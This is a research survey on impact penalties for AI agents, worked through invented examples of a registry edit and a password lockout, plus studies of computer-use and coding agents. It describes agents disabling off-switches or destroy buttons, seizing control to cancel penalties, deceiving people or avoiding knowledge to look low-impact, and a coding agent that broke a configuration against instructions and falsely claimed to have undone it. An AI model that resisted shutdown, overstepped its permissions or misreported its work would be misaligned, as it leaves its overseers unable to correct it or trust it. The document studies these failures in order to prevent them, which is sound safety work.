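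However, the new penalty doesn't cover the registry edit. The agent's task doesn't require the three lost files, so losing them leaves the agent's attainable utility for the task unchanged, and the penalty is 0 even after the restart. A penalty that counts only gains would ignore the loss even if the task did require them.

The new scale also penalises ordinary work heavily. Suppose an agent is ten steps from a goal worth 1 point. Moving one square closer raises its attainable utility to $0.99^9$, compared with $0.99^{10}$ if it waits. Dividing the difference by the loss from waiting, $0.99^{10} - 0.99^{11}$, again gives about 1.01. A single step towards the goal therefore receives the same penalty as taking the administrator right, as does any action that is the best one available and brings its reward only later.

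## Can a penalty see delayed harm without punishing everything?

All the measures described so far can penalize the registry edit for the lost files only if the agent's forecast runs past the restart. Researchers disagree about how much looking further ahead helps, because in many environments the differences forecast over a long period are large after every action, harmless or not.

### An off-switch two steps from shutdown

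The off-switch world that Turner and colleagues built is the closest thing to a direct experiment. If the agent doesn't disable the switch within the first two steps, the episode ends before it can reach its goal. An indicator turns yellow one step before the shutdown and red when it happens. Disabling the switch takes one touch and removes a single object, but it prevents the later shutdown. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone, even though it then can't finish its task.

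| Agent | Leaves the switch alone? |
|---|---|
| No penalty | No |
| AUP with nine-step rollouts | Yes |
| AUP with nine-step rollouts, inaction baseline | Yes |
| AUP without rollouts | No |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | No |
| AUP, losses only | No |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | No |

The four penalized agents that failed did so for two different reasons. AUP without rollouts compares disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later. With an auxiliary function that rewards staying on, this makes the scaled penalty only about 0.003, while finishing the task still leaves the agent with about 0.33 points. The starting-state version has the same fault, because the utilities attainable from the starting state already account for the agent later disabling the switch, so disabling it hardly changes them.

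The other two agents did use rollouts, but more foresight would not have helped them because their penalties counted only losses, and staying on is a gain.

Krakovna and colleagues ran their own tests in this world and found the same thing. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty counted gains too. The losses-only penalty for disabling the switch was zero, so increasing the penalty strength could not help. The crude unreachability measure had failed in the Box world but passed here, probably because an agent that has disabled the switch can no longer reach the state in which it is shut down.

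The two sets of results conflict on the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, every penalty with that baseline left the switch alone, and they suggest this is probably because disabling it is irreversible. The strength of the penalty may also matter. Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent did leave the switch alone when $\lambda$ was above 1, but at that setting finishing the task is no longer worthwhile. The best outcome in this test is an unfinished task, so an agent penalized too heavily to do anything gets a perfect score. Full AUP's result is more impressive because it also finished its tasks in the other four worlds with the same settings.

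The results also depend on how the designer represents a shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues report that the pattern they found did not hold in another off-switch world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

These tests are good evidence that a penalty needs both a forecast and a way of counting gains to stop an agent from disabling its off-switch. They are much weaker evidence about delayed harm in general. The shutdown came after two steps, and the rollouts covered nine. Turner and colleagues found that the exact length didn't matter as long as the rollout included the relevant events. A shutdown also eliminates reward under almost every auxiliary function, so the change shows up even with random functions, whereas losing three files affects only the functions that depend on those files.

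### The weight of a distant restart

A nine-step rollout would miss the registry edit's consequences entirely if the restart were 30 steps away. Krakovna and colleagues avoid a fixed cut-off by averaging over the whole simulated future, with less weight on later steps. If $V_x(s)$ is the value available from state $s$ and $I^k(s)$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing, the *rollout value* is

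$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(I^k(s)\big).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose the gap between acting and not acting is $g$ before the restart and $G$ from the restart onwards, $D$ steps later. The weighted average of the gap is then

$$g\,(1-\gamma^D) + G\,\gamma^D.$$

For the number of changed settings, $g$ is 1 and $G$ is 4, which gives $1 + 3\gamma^D$. Relative reachability and the attainable utility of the files both start from a gap of 0, because the agent could still restore the switch. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties for the edit are as follows:

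| Measure | Penalty for the edit | *D* = 30 | *D* = 500 | Tidy-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed settings | $1 + 3\gamma^D$ | 3.22 | 1.02 | 4 |
| Relative reachability | $0.875\,\gamma^D$ | 0.65 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Attainable utility of the files | $100\,\gamma^D$ | 74 | 0.7 | 0 |

The owners lose the same three files in both cases, but with the longer delay the loss has less than a hundredth of its full weight. Counting changed settings never ranks the edit above the tidy-up. The other two measures always do, but at 500 steps the margin is so small that other terms could outweigh it. If one of the auxiliary functions rewards a particular arrangement of the scratch settings, the tidy-up can get a penalty of about 3.9, and the edit's penalty is lower than that once the restart is more than about 320 steps away.

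Five hundred steps is a short time for a software agent. If each step takes ten seconds, it is less than an hour and a half. A server that restarts once a month does so every 259,200 steps. To give a loss that far in the future half its full weight, the designer would need a discount factor of about 0.999997.

A designer who knows when the restart is due could instead compare the two futures at a single step just after it, without discounting. The edit would then get its full penalty. But a comparison at one step leaves out everything after that step and any harm that has ended by then. For example, a comparison at step 100 would miss an outage that lasted from step 20 to step 80.

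Naiff and Goel consider having the agent commit to a whole plan for a fixed period and comparing that plan with doing nothing for the same period. This would avoid the earlier problem of the stepwise baseline penalizing an installer for restoring the startup switch. If the period is 40 steps and the restart comes at step 30, a plan that changes the switch and restores it before the restart gets no penalty, while a plan that leaves it changed gets a penalty of 4, so the agent has a reason to undo its changes within the period. Naiff and Goel would not extend this incentive to changes made long ago, since people may have since made decisions that rely on them. The penalty also doesn't cover losses that come after the period ends, such as one at step 500.

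None of this raises the lockout's scores, which are the same at any horizon.

### When every action changes everything

If discounting hides distant losses, the designer could discount very little and have the agent forecast far into the future. But even the smallest physical differences compound over time, until an action has affected almost everything. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for low-impact AI. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger affects the weather, which delays somebody's conception by a few seconds, so a different person is born.

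A system is *chaotic* if tiny differences in it grow into large ones. To see how this affects a penalty, suppose the computer in the eight-setting system also has 1,000 unused *noise settings*. At every step, it recalculates them from its complete state, so that any difference in that state changes about half of them. Every action then changes about 500 settings in addition to its intended effects, and undoing the action doesn't restore the noise settings' old values. If the penalty counts changes after the restart, the registry edit and the tidy-up both score about 504, and the lockout and the self-granted access both score about 501.

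The extra 500 is a problem only because doing nothing avoids it. Lindner and colleagues call the result an *inaction incentive*. With a strong penalty the agent does nothing at all, and a penalty weak enough to let it act also lets it cause real harm.

Suppose a careful way of doing a job earns 10 points and changes 1 setting. A shortcut earns 12 points but leaves the startup switch in a bad state, and it changes 5 settings in total after the restart. Without noise, the agent prefers the careful way to the shortcut if the penalty strength $\beta$ is above $(12-10)/(5-1) = 0.5$, and prefers it to doing nothing if $\beta$ is below $10/1 = 10$. The agent therefore chooses the careful way for any $\beta$ between 0.5 and 10, which leaves plenty of room for setting the penalty.

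With the noise settings, the careful method changes about 501 settings and the shortcut about 505. The lower limit is still 0.5, because the noise cancels out when the agent compares the two methods, but the upper limit falls to 10/501, about 0.02. No value of $\beta$ is both above 0.5 and below 0.02, so the agent never does the job carefully. It takes the shortcut when $\beta$ is below about 0.024 and does nothing when it is higher. Even with 38 noise settings instead of 1,000, there would be no value of $\beta$ at which the agent does the job carefully.

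Other measures can saturate, meaning that every action gets the maximum penalty. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on low impact, once the agent has decided to act, the penalty then has no effect on which action it chooses. For example, if any movement it makes will rearrange the whole atmosphere, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid creating a hurricane that serves its goal. The entry adds that this could happen late in an agent's development. During training, an agent with a simple model of the world would find that most of its actions leave most things untouched, so its penalty would appear to work. A more capable agent might then realize that all its actions affect everything.

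Lindner and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's incentive to do nothing grows as it gets better at predicting detailed consequences. They note that making the agent worse at prediction would not solve the problem, because it needs predictions to avoid side effects.

They also distinguish *typical* actions, which an agent needs for many tasks, from *atypical* ones. If the environment is highly sensitive to a typical action such as moving, the penalty prevents ordinary work. Sensitivity to an atypical action, such as firing a weapon, is less of a problem because the agent can do its job without taking that action. This distinction would help with many software agents, which rarely need to edit startup settings or replace passwords. It wouldn't help with installers or agents that manage user accounts. These actions are typical for them, and they have the most opportunities to do this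 kind of damage.

### Finding a strength that works

Delayed harm makes a useful range hard to find even when one exists. A designer who starts with a strong penalty and gradually weakens it has to notice when the agent's behaviour stops being safe. Naiff and Goel observe that the agent may know about some long-term effects that the people watching it do not. If the restart is 500 steps away and each trial lasts 100, the shortcut looks completely successful, so the designer would settle on a penalty strength that permits it.

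Armstrong and Levinstein describe another way the range can vanish, even without chaos. People may report and discuss the fact that an AI did anything at all, and this may influence economic policy or the development of later AIs. If the agent can predict these reactions, every useful action has a large impact, and no penalty strength is both safe and useful.

The available experiments provide little evidence about ranges of this kind, but in *SafeLife 1.0* the penalty nearly always reduced the agent's performance on its task, and no single strength was clearly best. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* therefore adjusts the strength while the agent is running, with formal guarantees about how often violations occur, so the designer doesn't have to guess one number in advance. However, if the scores behind the penalty leave out a loss 500 steps away, adjusting the strength is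 unlikely to make the penalty account for it.

### Cancelling the effects by taking control

A more worrying objection is that a far-sighted penalty might lead an agent to seek a great deal of control. If disturbing the weather counts as impact, an agent whose actions disturb the weather has a reason to control it. The Alignment Forum's entry describes an agent that secretly builds a weather-control system while painting cars, so that its later actions will disturb nothing. In another example, the agent edits its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing.

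The noise settings show how this could lower the agent's total penalty. Suppose the agent can stop the computer from recalculating them. Compared with doing nothing, this changes about 500 settings, so the agent receives one large penalty. After that, the penalty for each action covers only what the action changes directly. Ten small actions would bring a total penalty of about 5,010 without the freeze and about 510 with it. If the noise settings stood for the activities of other people on the network, the penalty would have encouraged an enormous intervention.

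In a small real example from *SafeLife 1.0*, the penalty made the agent more destructive towards patterns of yellow cells that appeared at random, because destroying new cells brought the grid closer to its original state. That penalty used the starting state as its baseline, a choice known to cause interference, so the result doesn't prove that better baselines would fail in the same way.

Capping the task reward but not the penalty, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, partly answers the objection. If the task can never be worth more than 10 points, and the agent can always avoid any penalty by doing nothing, it will not accept a plan with an expected penalty above 10. Taking over the weather should incur a far larger penalty than that. But this answer assumes that the measure rates the takeover as a large impact, and that the agent can still avoid any penalty by doing nothing. Under the inaction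 baseline, the second assumption fails after the agent's first action, because the world has already left its default course and the penalties continue even if the agent then does nothing. At that point, taking control could be the remaining option with the lowest penalty.

### Coarser variables and probabilities

One way to handle chaos is to describe the world in less detail. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop. The agent doesn't need to model each potential customer separately if broader totals are enough. In the eight-setting system, leaving out the noise settings restores the original scores and the useful range for $\beta$.

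A coarse description of the world works when someone knows which details are noise. But Lindner and colleagues point out that chaos also affects coarse variables, such as whether a storm hits a particular city. An advanced agent might also benefit from changing its own description of the world, and then the designer would no longer control how coarse it is.

Size is a poor guide to which variables to keep, as Naiff and Goel show with an example from Armstrong. An AI realizes that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that the planets' orbits will deviate significantly within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if measured by the mass displaced. A designer who kept only the large, stable features of a computer system could make the same mistake, because a coarse description would leave out details like a startup setting.

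A better reply is to compare probabilities instead of individual futures. Most penalties compare one simulated future with another, and in a chaotic world any two futures differ almost everywhere. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure already compares probabilities to assess the effect of switching on an AI, and Lindner and colleagues propose doing the same for an agent's actions. They would compare $p(s_t \mid A)$, the probability of each state at time $t$ given the agent's actions, with $p(s_t \mid B)$, its probability given the baseline actions. Both average over all disturbances that don't come from the agent. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that implemented the idea.

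A simple model shows how much this can help. Suppose a storm occurs if an odd number of small events happen. The agent decides one of these events, and there are $m$ others, each of which happens independently with probability $p$. If everything else stays the same, the agent's choice always determines whether the storm occurs, so comparing individual futures gives the largest possible difference. The difference in the *probability* of the storm is only

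$$(1-2p)^m.$$

With $p$ at 0.01 and 1,000 other events, this is about two in a billion. The agent cannot predict whether its choice will cause a storm or prevent one, and it receives almost no penalty for that choice. The registry edit keeps its full penalty because its effect on the files is certain.

Comparing probabilities also answers the point about the useful hurricane. An agent that wants a storm in a particular place has to predict that its action will cause one, which means predicting a large difference in the storm's probability.

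The Alignment Forum's entry objects that counting only foreseeable effects seems to confuse the world with the agent's knowledge of it. But an agent that doesn't know who its poison would hurt could still be penalized for releasing it, because it could predict that the number of poisoned people would rise. The measure therefore has to include some totals as well as individual outcomes, which means combining probabilities with well-chosen coarse variables.

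Two difficulties remain. The first is that the penalty counts more effects as the agent's knowledge improves. If the agent in the storm model learns the outcome of all but 10 of the other events, the difference in probability rises to about 0.82, and an innocent choice becomes a high-impact action. This brings back the incentive for very capable agents to do nothing, although predicting a real storm this way would take an extraordinary amount of information.

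The second is that the penalty counts fewer effects when the agent knows less. An agent that doesn't know about the restart predicts no lost files and receives no penalty for them. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent may even have an incentive to alter its own model so that its actions appear to have little impact. An agent could benefit without going that far, by not finding out what a setting does before changing it.

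### Keeping options open in a chaotic world

Krakovna has suggested a different reply, which is to measure options instead of states. In a chaotic world every action is irreversible, including inaction, because no agent can bring back the exact state it started from, but it may still be able to do the same things. After the agent walks across the room, every air molecule is somewhere else, but the owner can still put flowers in the vase. If the agent breaks the vase, the owner can't, however the air is moving.

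This fits with Lindner and colleagues, who trace the inaction incentive to measures that don't distinguish bad effects from ones people don't care about. For example, people would mind if an agent caused a hurricane, but not if it altered the weather slightly by moving around.

The reply works in the eight-setting system even with 1,000 noise settings. An auxiliary function that rewards readable files ignores the noise, so after the restart the tidy-up still has a gap of 0 and the registry edit a gap of 100. Harmless work gets no extra penalty, so $\beta$ still has a useful range. The designer can then use a much longer horizon. If the rollouts use a discount factor of 0.9999 while the attainable utilities keep theirs at 0.99, the penalty for the edit with the restart 500 steps away rises from 0.7 to about 95.

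Relative reachability does less well if it treats every complete configuration as a separate state. Each action then changes which noise patterns the agent can still reach, so the measure can penalize harmless actions too. Krakovna thinks random reward functions have a similar weakness, because in the real world they would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

The option-based reply therefore needs reward functions that depend on things people care about, but this seems easier to arrange than a penalty on states that still works in a chaotic environment. It also needs a model that can correctly predict, 500 steps ahead, the few things those functions depend on. An agent that can read the computer's documentation could reasonably be expected to do this for a scheduled restart. But for a failure like Cloudflare's, which the company's own engineers had not foreseen, a longer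 horizon would probably have added nothing to the penalty.

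## Whose options should count, and which ones?

Measures based on options can penalize delayed damage without penalizing every harmless action, as long as the agent forecasts far enough ahead. But they still give the lockout almost no penalty, because reachability and AUP both measure what the *agent* can still do as a stand-in for what people can do.

### The agent's options and the owners' options

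Suppose a designer writes an auxiliary reward function for exactly the right thing, the owners' access to their files. It gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the owners can open them, so permanent access is again worth 100. The agent then replaces the owners' password.

An agent trying to collect this reward would lose only one step restoring the old password, so its attainable utility falls from 100 to 99. The owners don't know the new password and, in this example, can't reset it, so their attainable utility under the same function falls from 100 to 0.

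A longer rollout doesn't help. A rollout of 500 steps simulates the owners being locked out for 500 steps, but the calculation then takes the most the agent could achieve from that point, which is still 99, so the gap stays at 1. A long enough rollout did help with the registry edit, because the restart puts the files out of the agent's reach as well. Nothing puts the password out of the agent's reach, so the formula keeps counting a repair that the agent may never make.

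AUP penalizes changes in the agent's own ability to achieve goals, although Turner's concept of impact concerns *people's* ability to get what they want. The method focuses on the agent because Turner expects catastrophes to come mostly from agents that gain power, which is useful for almost any goal. An agent with no incentive to gain power has little reason to take it from anyone, and the designer doesn't have to tell it who the people are or what they want. Turner accepts that a gap remains between the concept and any formula that implements it.

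The defence works for some lockouts. Suppose the owners plan to close the agent's account in 20 steps and the new password prevents this. Under an auxiliary function that rewards having an account, a rollout past that point gives 100 with the new password and 0 without it, as in the off-switch test. But if the owners had no such plan, the agent gains almost no power by replacing the password, because the owners had already given it the right to change passwords at any step. A penalty on the agent's power therefore protects the owners' ability to remove the agent much better than their ability to open their files.

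A more general weakness, which Stuart Armstrong showed in 2020, is that a penalty tied to one agent's abilities can fail to constrain a second agent that the first one builds.

### Measuring people's power directly

An alternative is to calculate what people can do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) criticizes reachability and AUP for taking the agent's perspective, and proposes a measure of human power instead.

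They start from a wide set of goals that a person might have, each defined as a set of states in which the person has what they want. For each goal $g$, $C_g(s)$ is the discounted probability that the person attains it from state $s$, given how the agent will act and how someone with that goal would behave. The person's power, in bits, is

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^2.$$

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Squaring the probabilities makes unreliable options count for less, so a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has $\log_2(4 \times 1/4) = 0$ bits.

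In the eight-setting system, suppose the owners might want to open the first file, the second, the third, or none. Ignoring discounting, they can attain all four goals and have 2 bits of power. After the lockout, or once a restart has destroyed the files, they can attain only the last goal and have 0 bits. The tidy-up doesn't reduce their power. The calculation uses what the agent *will* do, so if the agent is going to keep the new password, its ability to give it back doesn't increase the owners' power. This removes the fault in AUP. For the same reason, self-granted access doesn't reduce the owners' power if the agent will never use it against them.

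When several people are involved, Heitzig and Potham combine their power so that losses to the weakest count most. With their inequality parameter set to 1, the total is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-I_h(s)}.$$

Two colleagues with 1 bit of power each give a total of 0. If the agent locks one of them out, the total falls below 0 however much power the other gains, so helping one person can never make up for taking away the other's last choice.

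These formulas define the agent's whole objective, which is to increase people's power over time, rather than a penalty. The agent favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) reports a test of an earlier version in a small gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and a goal square. The robot was told only that the person might want to reach any open square. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

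The 2026 paper also derives that an agent with this objective asks for confirmation before an action that cannot be undone, because people give some orders by mistake. This behaviour would be useful with passwords and startup settings. In a simple model with a 10 per cent error rate, the agent asks once and then obeys.

Some researchers have trained agents using a related idea, *empowerment* in the older, information-theoretic sense, but applied to a person's actions instead of the agent's. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes agents trained this way in a cooking game and a gridworld, with no model of what the person wanted. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model, training a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice.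 In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time.

That is encouraging evidence about usefulness, but it is little evidence about small actions with large consequences. The assistant learns where to stop from how predictable the next stretch of text is. A line that sets a dangerous startup option could be entirely predictable, and the assistant would then write it without stopping.

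### Helping one person at another's expense

If an agent counts people's options, it matters whose options it counts. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in five-by-five gridworlds that also contained a bystander. They compared the bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant to its empowerment with an assistant that moved at random. The table shows the share of 100 generated layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant.

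| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants had no incentive either to harm the bystander or to avoid harming them. One stayed on the bystander's goal square. Another froze the bystander whenever the two people came close to each other. This is a fair gridworld equivalent of a lockout, because it takes one action, moves nothing and leaves somebody unable to act.

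Comparing the trained assistant with a random one probably inflates some of these figures. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant left the box there. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident, so the measure counts a failure to help as a loss. The researchers also looked only three steps ahead, too few to include most delayed effects.

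In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective increased it in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward under this joint objective. Yang and colleagues used equal weights and point out that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. An agent on a company network would face the same problem with hundreds of people, many of whom it has never dealt with.

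### A model of people, and its weaknesses

An agent needs to know much more to calculate people's options than to calculate its own. In the registry edit with the restart 30 steps away, the owners lose nothing if they would notice the bad setting and restore it. If they would never look, they lose their files after 30 steps, and their attainable utility falls from 100 to about 26. The penalty is either 0 or about 74, depending on what the agent believes about the owners' attention. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" here, in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of how people behave. For an agent that gains from the edit, a model in which the owners are attentive would be convenient because it would remove the penalty.

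A good world model is hard to build even when it doesn't include people. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn written descriptions of nine simple games into formal models that a planner could use. Of 135 results, 134 were mechanically valid, but only 28 of those exactly matched the reference. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since two sound models can divide the same situation into different states. But the most common error was adding structure that the reference didn't contain. If an agent's model gives people options they don't have, the agent will underestimate how much it takes from them. Reachability and AUP also need a world model, so they share this problem, but measures of human power add a second model that can be wrong.

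An agent can also change people's options by changing their beliefs, because what a person can achieve depends partly on what they think will happen. Heitzig and Potham expect that their agent might mislead people about one another when the truth would make cooperation harder. They suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and what the agent's model predicts.

The incentive is worse if the agent protects what people *believe* they can achieve. In an example from the discussion of Turner's work, a driver who keeps thinking will realize that the car is about to go over a cliff. The agent distracts the driver because that realization would lower their estimate of what they can achieve. In the eight-setting system, an agent protecting the owners' beliefs would have no reason to avoid the registry edit if it could keep them from discovering that the files were gone.

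The most serious drawback is that the agent may disable its off-switch. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings of their model, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can never help anybody again. They aren't sure this is undesirable, since the robot does it only when doing so increases human power by their measure. But if the measure is wrong, people may need the destroy button just when the robot calculates that they are better off without it. AUP is stronger here because its penalty for self-protection doesn't depend on calculating whether people benefit.

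### Can a measure rank options without values?

Counting people's options instead of the agent's doesn't settle which options matter. Suppose the owners can also set one of the scratch settings either way. Each of their four file goals now comes in two versions, so they have eight goals, or 3 bits. If the scratch setting gets stuck, four goals remain, a loss of 1 bit. If they lose one file instead, six goals remain, a loss of about 0.42 bits. By this measure, losing a setting that nobody cares about counts more than twice as much as losing a file.

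Sceptics think every measure of impact will have this trouble. Lindner and colleagues use their chemical plant example to argue that a deviation measure needs some notion of value, and that choosing suitable value functions brings back the difficulty of specifying a reward correctly. A participant in an online discussion of impact measures went further, arguing that if describing the world properly already takes as much human input as learning people's values, the designer could learn the values and skip the impact measure.

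A defender of AUP can answer that some losses matter under almost any values. In the eight-setting system, this is true of shutting the agent down but much less true of destroying the files. Suppose each of the 256 configurations has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent settles in the best one it can reach. The highest of $n$ such rewards averages $n/(n+1)$. Ignoring the steps it takes to get there, the agent's attainable utility averages about 99.6 before any damage. Shutting the agent down reduces this to 0. Destroying all three files leaves 32 reachable configurations and an average attainable utility of about 97.0. This is a loss of only 2.6, compared with 100 for a function that rewards readable files.

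Many high-leverage actions on a computer would score just as low if the penalty used random goals, because they destroy one archive or shut out one department but leave most imaginable goals as easy to achieve as before.

Krakovna replies to the sceptics that an impact measure may depend on human values if it needs less information about them than a full account would. Designers could learn weights on states, or infer what people value from how they have already arranged the world.

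### Reading preferences from the state of the world

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already shaped the places where they live and work. If a robot enters a room that someone has used for a long time and finds an unbroken vase in the middle, that person has probably been walking around it.

Their algorithm considers possible reward functions, each of which gives weights $\theta$ to features such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting more or less sensibly under one of them. For each candidate it adds up the probability of every past that could have led to the present state $s_0$, and it then picks the weights that make this state most likely:

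$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\ \ln \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta).$$

The robot adds the inferred reward to the one its designer specified. Shah and colleagues compared this method with relative reachability and with a penalty on changed features:

| Test | Changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare a vase in the way | pass | pass | pass |
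| Spare a moving toy train | fail | pass | pass |
| Use a battery to keep a train running, when the task reward mentions the train | only with a weak penalty | only with a weak penalty | pass |
| The same, when the task reward doesn't mention it | fail | fail | pass |
| Collect apples, with no task reward at all | fail | fail | pass |
| Spare a vase far from Alice's usual route | pass | pass | fail |

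The battery tests show the main advantage over an impact penalty. Using up a battery is irreversible, but one battery was already missing and the train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice approved of using batteries to run the train. The apple test is a less fair comparison, because an impact penalty isn't meant to give the agent a task.

The last row matters most for small actions. Alice would never have passed the distant vase, so the robot could not tell from finding it intact whether she cared about it, and broke it. Startup settings are often like that vase. If careless administrators leave a switch in its bad position half the time and careful ones never do, finding it in the good position doubles the odds that the owners care. But if hardly anybody opens that setting, and even careless administrators leave it bad only 1 per cent of the time, the odds rise by about 1 per cent.

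The robot might still protect the switch indirectly. If the owners have worked to keep their files, the robot can infer that they value the files, and if it also knows what happens at the restart, it will leave the switch alone. This depends on the robot knowing how its world works and on somebody having listed the relevant features by hand, and Shah and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic. To protect the owners from the lockout, that list would have to include whether they can log in.

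In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) relaxed both assumptions by training networks to pick out features and to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it. Given a single state, their algorithm could reproduce a skill in a physics simulator. This is progress beyond gridworlds, but copying a skill doesn't test whether an agent can tell which side effects people would mind.

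Lindner and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which a high impact score prompts the agent to consult its designer. They also mention earlier work in which an agent chooses the most informative questions about which features it may change. A question is much less disruptive than a refusal, so the designer can set the threshold low. But if the score is based on the agent's own options, the lockout never scores above 1 out of 100, and the agent would replace the password without asking. The agent might ask about the registry edit, but get permission from somebody who doesn't know what the setting does.

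### Impact measure or value learning?

The test for interference removes the task reward and checks whether the agent still has a reason to act. It also helps classify these methods. Under an impact penalty with a sound baseline, the agent should do nothing. Shah and colleagues' robot collects apples, so their method is value learning, as they describe it themselves. Heitzig and Potham's robot fetches a key. It hasn't learned what any particular person wants, but it pursues its own goal on people's behalf, and mistakes in that goal can make it interfere where a penalty would only have made it hold back.

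A penalty on *lost* human options would pass this test. Heitzig and Potham mention a version in which people's power must not fall below its starting level, though they note that there may be no plan that satisfies it. Comparing with inaction would be safer, because a starting-state baseline gives the agent an incentive to interfere. Such a penalty would still be an impact measure, but it could no longer be called neutral about values. In the eight-setting system, the designer would have to tell the agent that the owners exist, need to log in, and may want any of the three files but don't care about the scratch settings.

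That is far less than a full account of what the owners want, and an administrator could write most of it down in an afternoon. The list for a whole company would be long, and the agent would have to learn much of it. Heitzig and Potham describe how the agent could do this gradually, starting from all possible goals and giving more weight to those that people turn out to have. The more it relies on those weights, the closer it comes to ordinary value learning, with no natural dividing line between the two. Penalizing the lockout takes very little of this knowledge, because the penalty only has to count the owners' loss of access.

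## What software agents show about small changes and large damage

The registry edit and the lockout are invented examples, but language-model agents now change settings, files and passwords on real computers. Studies of these agents show that changing one setting can do serious damage. They don't yet show how common such damage is, or how often a penalty on the size of a change would have failed to prevent it.

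### Harm from harmless requests

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by clicking, typing and running commands. They took 66 ordinary tasks and had a language model reword them into 361 requests that were still harmless but often vaguer. A program then ran the agent on each request, checked for harm and adjusted the wording, up to ten times. Their main results include only tasks that the agent had completed five times in the original wording without doing harm.

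With Claude 4.5 Haiku as the agent, this search found a harmful run for up to 72.5 per cent of 109 requests about the operating system, and for up to 60.8 per cent of 194 requests that involved several applications. The stronger Claude 4.5 Opus did harm on about 86 per cent of a sample of 120. Newer models have since replaced both. The search deliberately looked for wordings that led to harm, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary users would run into it. People checked 166 of the runs that the automatic judge had marked as harmful, and agreed with it on about 80 per cent of them.

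Some of the harm came from very small changes. In the paper's main example, a user wants a restricted account for remote login, and the agent turns on password login for the whole machine. In another, a user asks not to be blocked by permissions in future, and the agent may respond by letting every user of the computer edit a file. Other harm came from large changes. When a request ended with a vague instruction to "clean up", agents deleted source files or project folders.

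Jones and colleagues also had a language model sort the successful wordings, the 437 for Haiku into 29 groups and the 87 for Opus into 13. The groups describe what was vague about the request and what harm followed, but not how much of the computer the agent changed.

The researchers also checked 50 runs that the judge had marked as harmless and found that it was wrong about one. In that run, the agent had changed a code editor's autosave setting, which had nothing to do with its task. One case proves little, but a judge could easily overlook a single changed setting.

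For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 user reports of problems with 13 coding models and tools from GitHub, where developers share code and track faults. Language models narrowed these down to 789. Human reviewers then confirmed 547 as real safety failures and rated 326 of those (60 per cent) at the top two of five severity levels.

In one report, a developer told an agent to add new code and leave all existing code alone. The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. It then falsely claimed to have undone the edit. In another report, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code. A penalty on the size of a change would probably have prevented the second failure, but it might have missed a small configuration edit.

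More than 65 per cent of the confirmed failures happened during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. This fits the concern about high-leverage actions, which are likely to occur in configuration work. But people rarely report a configuration change that goes well, and they are more likely to report a serious failure than a trivial one. The reports therefore can't show what share of configuration changes go wrong, and they probably overstate how severe the typical failure is.

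Neither study measures the size of a change separately from its harm. Jones and colleagues combine reversibility, scope and impact in one severity rating, while Al Hasan and Biswas combine damage with the effort of repair. Both scales are reasonable for deciding which failures to address first, but to test the footprint view, researchers would need to count the changed files or settings in each case, rate the harm separately, and include many harmless edits. The office replicas that Pysklo and colleagues built already record every changed database field, so the counting could be automated.

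### Sorting actions by how they can be undone

Several recent methods assess an action by its kind or consequences rather than its size. They apply to *tools*, functions that a language model can call, such as one that sends an email or edits a file.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a test world in which each tool has a label for its effect and a separate list of the resources it reads and writes. Sending an email adds only one message to a mailbox, but the tool is labelled "destructive" because the recipients may already have read the message. The agent must ask the user to confirm a destructive action before taking it. A small model trained without the labels learned to ask before using particular tools, but asked much less often before using new ones. Such a model might ask before deleting a calendar event but not before changing an unfamiliar startup setting.

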